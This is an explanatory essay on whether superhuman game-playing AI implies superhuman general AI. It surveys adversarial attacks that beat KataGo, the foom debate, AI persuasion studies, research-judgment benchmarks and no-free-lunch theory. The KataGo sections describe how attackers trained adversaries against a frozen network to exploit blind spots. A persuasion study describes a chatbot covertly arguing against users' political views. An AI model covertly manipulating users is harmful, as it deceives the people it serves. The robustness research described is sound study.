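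Finally, the program chooses from a fixed list of moves. Programmers could write down all 11,259 entries in the list for shogi in advance, but nobody could list everything one might say in a negotiation. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's approach as most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information. Other methods have beaten professional poker players.

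Few activities meet all these conditions. Go meets them about as well as any, so one might expect a Go program trained this way to have hardly any weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. It is a little more flexible than its predecessors because a single network handles many board sizes and rules, according to KataGo's training website. It is also far stronger than any human professional in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a strategy that would beat it.

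Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. In ordinary self-play, both sides learn, and the program's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way it does. Here only the adversary learned, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could not see or change the network's parameters, but it could query the network on any position. An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so they started it against an early, weak version and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

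The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo was using Tromp-Taylor rules, under which stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory. The adversary left such stones on the board and induced KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This weakness was arguably a technicality, and it was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing when passing could affect the outcome, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

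They repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group.

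This "cyclic" adversary was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour even on powerful home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary was bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it.

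Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

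### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. This soon stopped the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a May 2023 network that had this defense, the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same trick.

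Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one defense, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well cyclic attacks worked. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the non-profit FAR.AI. Search is measured in visits per move.

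| Program attacked | Defense | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
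| New transformer program | Different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not a strict ranking, because the attackers had different amounts of training, but the defenses clearly helped. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of game records from the research, includes a win by Pelrine over the December 2023 network, but that network used only one visit per move.

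However, none of the defenses produced what Tseng and colleagues wanted, a program that a human could not trick into a losing blunder that people would avoid. They also found a new attack, which they named the "gift" attack. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

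What surprises me most about these results is how little the defenders generalized.

The cyclic attacks in the nine rounds differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and each version about equally easy to defend against. The program learned to beat each attacker it had met, usually in more than 95% of games, but a new variation could defeat it again.

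The cause is still uncertain. Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer result suggests this is not the full explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose a shared mistake. For example, it does not learn to defend a ring if its copies do not know how to attack one.

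KataGo's public training run had moved to transformer models by September 2026. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that this change alone will remove the weakness, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would. They suggest training against a larger variety of attacks, or against a population of different opponents. In their nine-round defense, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

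### Superhuman on average

KataGo's losses are compatible with its having been superhuman, because its strength depends on which positions come up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program loses every game decided by a large ring, but that only one ordinary game in 10,000 is decided that way. The weakness lowers its average win rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice, but an opponent who can produce a ring in every game will always win. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

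Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they rank players in a single order of strength. In theory, an idealized form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the training of real programs can evidently stop well short of that and still produce superhuman results against ordinary opponents.

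Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be hard to exploit, though they accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The attackers could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and look up its likely reply to any move. Nobody has been able to do this to a Go professional, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people have exploitable blind spots of their own. The experiments do show that people lack this one and can correct such a mistake much more easily. A novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of it after training on many examples.

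## The argument from game-playing systems to general AI

Machines play chess and Go far better than any person in ordinary games, and a general AI might pull ahead of people at most other things in the same way. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. In games, machines went quickly from below the best people to far above them.
2. The features of games that allowed this also hold for most tasks that matter.
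3. A general AI would gain its abilities in the way that game-playing systems gained theirs.

If all three are true, a general AI would soon be far superhuman at most things, though it could still have strange gaps. Few people state the argument this plainly, but parts of it are common. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a special-purpose algorithm was enough to play excellent chess, and speculated that general reasoning might also come from some surprisingly simple algorithm.

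### How quickly machines overtook people

Go is the best example for premise 1. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a 2017 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky observed that Go programs had advanced in two years from never coming close to beating a professional to being far superhuman. AlphaGo Zero needed three days of self-play to pass a standard that people had taken centuries to reach.

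Chess took much longer. Programs of the mid-1960s posed no threat to a master, and home computers could not compete with strong amateurs until about 1991. The best players still had a chance against programs for roughly ten years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training do not include the decades researchers spent finding the method. Results in some more complicated games are less clear-cut. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019, but only with a restricted set of the game's characters.

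So premise 1 is true of Go and only partly true of chess. But both games show that the level of the best people is not a natural stopping point. There is no reason to expect a program that learns by self-play to slow down there, because nothing in its training depends on how well people play.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence about general AI as well as about Go. He and the economist Robin Hanson had long argued about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky recalled the debate, Hanson expected AI to need much accumulated knowledge and many special components from many companies, which would keep any single project from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it, and one laboratory had built it around a single, fairly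 simple network. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI, but he argued that if Hanson were right, even narrow AI should not have advanced like this.

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools with superhuman results. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and simple statistical methods often predict better. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he doubted that it was close to the last one an AGI would need. Most software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is the hard part. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson had compared the scope of an AGI to that of a nation, and that of a Go program to a single product's. One invention can transform a product, but it makes much less difference to a nation, which does thousands of things. He asked anyone who thought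 AI was an exception to collect data on software projects and show it.

Later events partly matched what both Yudkowsky and Hanson expected. Commenting under Yudkowsky's essay a few years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought many of the same points applied to OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple standard design and a lot of computing power to beat many specialized programs. Language models also handle a range of tasks much closer to a nation's than to a product's, which Hanson had doubted a few simple tools could do. In Hanson's favor, the models got their breadth from human writing, the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without, and several companies have built models of similar ability.

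### Whether other tasks resemble games

Premise 2 is the most doubtful of the three, because self-play depends on fast simulation, a clear result and a fixed list of moves. In its defense, many valuable tasks come close to meeting these conditions. A computer can run a new program to see whether it passes its tests, or check a proof line by line. For other tasks, developers can write simulators and scoring rules.

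The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that chess has misled people about AI. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), he notes that chess players can see the whole position and that the rules are simple and leave nothing to chance, so a program can always improve with better algorithms and more calculation. Knowledge matters at least as much for translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organization. Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they contain little that she doesn't already know. To learn more, she would need experiments, which are slow. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament. Lee suspects that AI will level off around human performance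 on many tasks, and that different AIs will have different strengths.

Hidden information is probably not the main obstacle, since programs have also beaten professionals at poker. Lee's point about knowledge is more serious, because a system that learns only from human writing might stop near the limits of what people know. Even that system would not resemble any one person, because nobody has reached those limits in more than a few subjects. The argument also leaves open how much a machine could discover by thinking harder about facts people already have.

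Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, draws a different distinction, between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Chess and Go are well-structured because they have a defined starting state, a fixed set of moves and a definite test of success. Climate change is an ill-structured problem. Venice, for example, could raise its buildings or install flood barriers, and there may be no definitive way to tell afterwards whether it chose well. Roitblat argues that when AI seems to solve an ill-structured problem, people have usually turned it into a well-structured one first.

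Roitblat also doubts that current models can have new insights, and he uses a puzzle to illustrate what an insight is. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try every arrangement, but it is quicker to notice that each domino covers one square of each color. The missing corners are the same color, so 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other are left, and the task is impossible. Roitblat wrote that language models could repeat such insights from the web, but could not produce one for a problem that nobody had solved. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have refuted this. His claim that people still do the structuring has held up better, since human mathematicians posed the problems.

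### Headroom

Even a task that suits self-play perfectly may leave little to gain. AlphaZero's method could produce a flawless player of tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), but so can an afternoon's practice, and two flawless players always draw. The argument from games therefore also needs headroom, which is how much better than the best people it is possible to be. Some AI researchers use a scale like this one:

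| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some against people |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally able people |
| Superhuman | Reliably beats the best people |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its performance |
| Strongly superhuman | Is far above people, often in ways they don't understand |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better |

Systems do not always pass through these levels in order. An optimal tic-tac-toe program is only par-human against a careful adult, because both play perfectly. KataGo is superhuman in normal play but not efficient, because a person could see the danger to ring-shaped groups that it fails to defend.

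Chess has a lot of headroom. Lee gives Stockfish's Elo rating as 3,545 and that of Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, as 2,839. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points below an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. For a gap of 706 points, this comes to about 0.017, so Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. Nobody knows how far Stockfish still is from perfect play.

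Weather forecasting is different because, although computers do it far better than unaided people, small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow much faster than that. Meteorologists generally put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks, so even a superintelligence could not tell us whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

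The limit on persuasion depends on the listener. Someone with strong opinions, or with something to lose by changing them, may stay unconvinced however good the argument is. Nobody can calculate this limit, so we have to estimate it from experiments.

*What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a cautious lesson from chess about artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. It won by controlling the center, capturing pieces and protecting its king, as people do, but more consistently. The essay estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. By these estimates, AlphaZero would fall to about 1,500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. This figure is an extrapolation, and it doesn't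 account for the traps that an engine could learn to set for a weaker opponent. But the essay is right that being much better at a task does not overcome every disadvantage in resources.

Yudkowsky replied that chess is too simple to support this conclusion. He argued that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in more complicated and less familiar domains. A superintelligence could do no better than a short program at tic-tac-toe, while modern Russia could easily conquer the Earth of the 11th century. He places chess much closer to tic-tac-toe. Go gives his view some support, because the best programs play openings that experts used to think were bad, and professionals have copied them. Another commenter answered that Russia's advantage comes largely from its factories and equipment, and that two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not conquer anything. The commenter also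 suggested that extra intelligence may stop helping sooner in complicated settings.

Both could be right, because tasks can be complicated in different ways. A stronger mind has more room to do better at a task with many undiscovered strategies than at one that depends on events nobody can measure or predict, such as forecasting the weather, which is far more complicated than chess.

### Proofs

Mathematics is probably the field of research most like a board game. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, every step must follow from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so a computer can accept or reject the whole proof. This makes proving a theorem a checkable task, one whose result a computer can score correctly, with little computation and no human judgment.

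Progress on such tasks in 2026 looked much like progress in Go. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

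The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard for any computer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This seems to fully meet Roitblat's demand for an insight into an unsolved problem.

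In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent of a matrix look similar. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions. The timing fits Hanson's expectation that no team would get very far ahead of the others.

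Tasks whose results can be checked still differ in how much room they leave for improvement. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast algorithms can be. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened that proof. One of the assumptions concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers believed that the work had to grow essentially as n^2, where n is the length of the list. The new exponent is 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this saves about 1.6% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the theorem is remarkable but would hardly speed up any actual calculation.

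These results strongly support premise 2 for mathematics and the theory of computation. However, a proof checker cannot determine which theorems are worth proving, and many tasks have no equivalent of Lean.

### Persuasion

No computer can tell whether an argument deserved to change someone's mind. Researchers can measure whether it did, but only by asking people, which is slow and expensive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

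The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had an average of eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others were selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved people, compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and how much further the AI moved people.

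| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's.

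The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI may not have needed to be accurate to persuade people.

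The fourth experiment used real money. People who talked to an AI about the charity Save the Children gave 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised donations by about 7 pence.

The AI is therefore superhuman at this kind of persuasion, but its lead over humans is far smaller than Stockfish's. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups, so the AI still failed to win over about half of them. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect.

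Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a less direct approach on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. So an AI can be very persuasive in a conversation about a particular question, yet have almost no influence when it argues in passing.

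Persuasion counts against premise 2 as a general claim, because AI's lead over people is much smaller there than in chess. But it also shows that a machine can surpass people at a task without game-like training in it. Hackenburg and colleagues used general models instructed to provide a lot of information, not a program that had practiced on millions of simulated listeners.

### Research judgment

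Scientific research falls between proofs and persuasion in how easily it can be scored. Some results are easy to score, but it is harder to say in advance which experiment is worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose experiments and interpret the results as well as human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

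Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgment from programming skill by having each model or person only propose experiments, while a fixed AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialized chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

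The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This appears to be the rapid overtaking that the argument from games predicts.

But the quality of the final results, regardless of how long they took, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, without a similar speedup. The models also did well without much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and it found none with a major component new to the research literature. Most combined or tuned known methods. The experts' submissions had no such components either, so originality isn't a clear human advantage here. The experts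 were better at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

TasteVal's tasks are also deliberately easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and researchers normally see their score on a practice set. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all practice scores in four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts also never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too. Still, this is the most direct test of premise 2 here, because it changed how easy the work was to check and left the rest of the task much the same. It suggests that some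 of the models' success depends on a clear score, which much real research lacks.

### Whether reward is enough

The best-known defense of premise 3, which concerns how a general AI would learn, is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). *Reward is enough* proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game, but it learned openings, tactics and endgames because it needed them to win. In a richer environment, an agent would need more abilities. To collect as many round pebbles as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. If so, a single simple goal in a complex world could lead to general intelligence.

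Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn all this. An agent that starts by acting randomly on a beach could take a very long time to found its first company. This leaves a large gap in the argument from games, which needs the general AI to become superhuman *soon*.

Roitblat criticized the proposal in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He considers it circular to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He also argues that AlphaZero owed much of its success to its designers. Reward can select among the actions available to a system, but someone has to supply those actions. AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't throw the board on the floor.

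The charge of circularity is only partly fair, because Silver and colleagues make a prediction that could turn out to be false. They predict that many different simple rewards would each produce perception, language and social skill without anyone aiming for them. Roitblat's point about the designers is stronger, since even MuZero needed its programmers to supply a list of actions and a working copy of each game.

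Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing every goal to one number. A Go program has a single clear objective, but most real decisions involve several that conflict. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If its reward is a weighted average of the two scores, at least one extreme plan always gets 5 or more, while the balanced plan gets 4. The robot will therefore never pick the balanced plan, whatever the weights, even if its owner wants exactly that. Rewarding the lower of the two scores could fix this example, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent some preferences, such as putting safety strictly first and using speed only to break ties. This is a good reason to expect trouble in specifying what a general AI should do, but it does not show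 that reward would fail to make the AI highly capable.

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) reject one route from games to general AI, in which a system like AlphaZero suddenly becomes a general agent by improving itself. They argue that a machine can acquire new beliefs by learning, but has to derive new desires from those it already has or get them from outside. A general agent needs desires that can guide it in many different contexts. If a program's desires concern only board positions, learning more about the board will not produce such desires. They accept that people could build a general agent on purpose, so their argument does not count against premise 3 for any AI whose developers give it broader goals.

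Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers on learning from reward, have since conceded part of the case against premise 3. They write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems. Language models became much broader by learning from human data, but they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next systems to combine the two approaches. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

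"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes extending the trial-and-error learning of game-playing systems to other subjects through "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. A system that learns only to please experts cannot discover methods that they undervalue, and grounded rewards avoid this limit.

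Premise 3 is partly true of today's models, since only part of their training uses rewards. How much those rewards can improve them will depend on how quickly results arrive. AlphaZero could play a training game of chess in a few seconds. A health assistant that tests each exercise plan for three months could try thousands of plans at once on different people, but it would get only four rounds of results a year.

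## What "general" means, and whether generality has a cost

A general AI that spread its resources over every kind of task might do each one less well than a specialist. If the loss were large, it might never surpass people at medicine or law by as much as Stockfish does at chess. Researchers disagree about how large the loss would be, partly because they use "general" in at least three senses.

The most obvious meaning of "general" is broad performance, or how many kinds of task a system can do now. Another, based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, is efficient learning, or how little experience a system needs to learn a new task. In theoretical work, "general" often means universal. A universal system could learn anything that any computer can compute, given unlimited time, memory and data.

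| | Broad performance | Efficient learning | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Everyday tasks and perhaps one profession | High for the kinds of task people meet | Arguably yes, with unlimited time and paper |
| AlphaZero's algorithm | One game per trained network | Low: 44 million games to learn chess | No: it needs a fixed board and list of moves |
| A 2026 language model | Very high | Low in training, often high from examples in its instructions | Arguably yes, with unlimited external memory |

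A language model needs trillions of words of training text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Once trained, it can often follow a new rule after two or three examples, but the network itself doesn't change, so it won't retain the rule unless the surrounding software saves it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists continual learning among the clear limitations of today's models.

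Chollet shows that a program can be highly skilled with little ability to learn. In his example, a program has a table of millions of situations from a video game, each stored with the best action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one and copies its action. With unlimited data, this would "solve" any video game, but the program would be no better at learning its thousandth game than its first.

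Universality also doesn't make a system good at learning. Given enough memory, a home computer from the 1980s can run any program that a supercomputer can, but that alone doesn't enable it to learn French. We could make it a universal learner of a sort by having it try every possible program, shortest first, until one fits the data. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and at a billion programs per second it would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. A system can therefore be fully general in this sense and have no useful generality in the other two.

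### No free lunch

The best-known mathematical argument against general-purpose learners is a family of results called the no free lunch theorems. Suppose a learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and has to guess the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the theorem for this case. If every possible assignment of answers to inputs is equally likely, then every learner has the same expected error rate on the inputs it hasn't seen:

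expected error = (|Y| − 1) / |Y|,

where |Y| is the number of possible answers. This is 1/2 for yes-or-no questions and 9/10 for recognizing the ten digits, which is exactly how often a blind guess would fail.

A small example with three inputs, a, b and c, and yes-or-no answers shows why. There are eight possible functions. Two learners are given the answers for a and b and have to predict the answer for c. "Repeat" predicts the same answer as for b, and "Switch" predicts the opposite.

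| a | b | c | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. Whatever the answers for a and b, two functions remain, and they give different answers for c. Any guess about c is right for one and wrong for the other, so no learner can do better.

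The theorem applies to specialized systems as well as general ones, so it doesn't prove that each problem needs its own specialized system, though it is often cited as proof of this. Averaged over all possible problems, a protein-folding program, a physicist and random guessing all do equally well. A specialist beats random guessing at its own task because its built-in assumptions suit that task, but it does worse on problems where those assumptions are false. A general AI would need assumptions that suit most of the tasks it actually meets. Whether such assumptions exist depends on the world and can't be deduced from the theorem.

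### Why real tasks are different

Lattimore and Hutter reject the premise that all functions are equally likely. On that premise, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. They prefer to give simple functions more weight, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but a program that produces the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to list them, because they have no pattern.

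Almost all strings are patternless. Fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so an average over all possible problems is almost entirely an average over random noise, which nobody can learn to predict.

Giving simple functions more weight changes the result. In the example with three inputs, suppose "always yes" and "always no" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six functions share the remaining half, with 1/12 each. After two yeses, the probability that the third answer is also yes is

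(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

Repeat now beats Switch whenever the first two answers agree, and they do equally well when those answers differ. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner can beat chance in the same way when the weights are based on Kolmogorov complexity, though they call this result extremely weak.

They also describe a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its data, and show that it does well on any structured problem if it gets good training examples. No computer can run it exactly, because its measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. It can fail badly if the examples are poorly chosen. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the right answer is always the first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", and it gets the other eight wrong. A random selection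 would almost certainly have prevented this. KataGo's trouble with rings may have a similar cause.

Computable systems seem to share the preference for simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3 was much more likely to generate number sequences with short descriptions, and that this tendency was stronger in its larger, better versions. Even untrained language models favored simple sequences.

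They also took networks designed for recognizing pictures and gave them data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row of a table into an "image" in which every pixel was one entry, so nearby pixels had nothing to do with each other. The networks still learned, and Goldblum and colleagues could prove limits on how badly they would do on new data. The simplest version of such a limit is

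error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the length in bits of the compressed rule that the network has learned, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. A rule of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples perfectly should be wrong on no more than about 6% of new cases from the same source, with 99% confidence. The formula does not refer to the subject of the data. A short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by luck, whether it concerns airplanes or proteins.

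This is a good reply to the claim that the no free lunch theorems rule out general AI. It also fits the history of machine learning, where one design, the transformer, has replaced many methods built for particular kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues add that a system can choose between many specialized learners by testing each on data held back from training, with little loss of accuracy. But they don't show that a general learner will equal the best specialist, whose assumptions may suit its task even better than a preference for simplicity does.

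These results suggest that an AGI would be competent at most tasks that have a pattern, with failures where its training examples were unrepresentative. They give no reason to expect an AGI to be useless outside one domain, as a chess engine is.

### Best on average, but not at everything

If generality means doing well across many tasks, we can try to measure it with an average. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score for an agent π is

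Υ(π) = sum over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

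AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, starts with the formula's weights, and updates them as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. No agent beats AIXI's average, but Genewein and colleagues point out that some agents get more reward than AIXI in particular environments.

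A game with two doors shows how this can happen. In one world the left door always gives a point, and in the other the right door does. The two worlds are equally likely. An agent chooses a door ten times.

| Agent | Left-door world | Right-door world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Start left, switch after a miss | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

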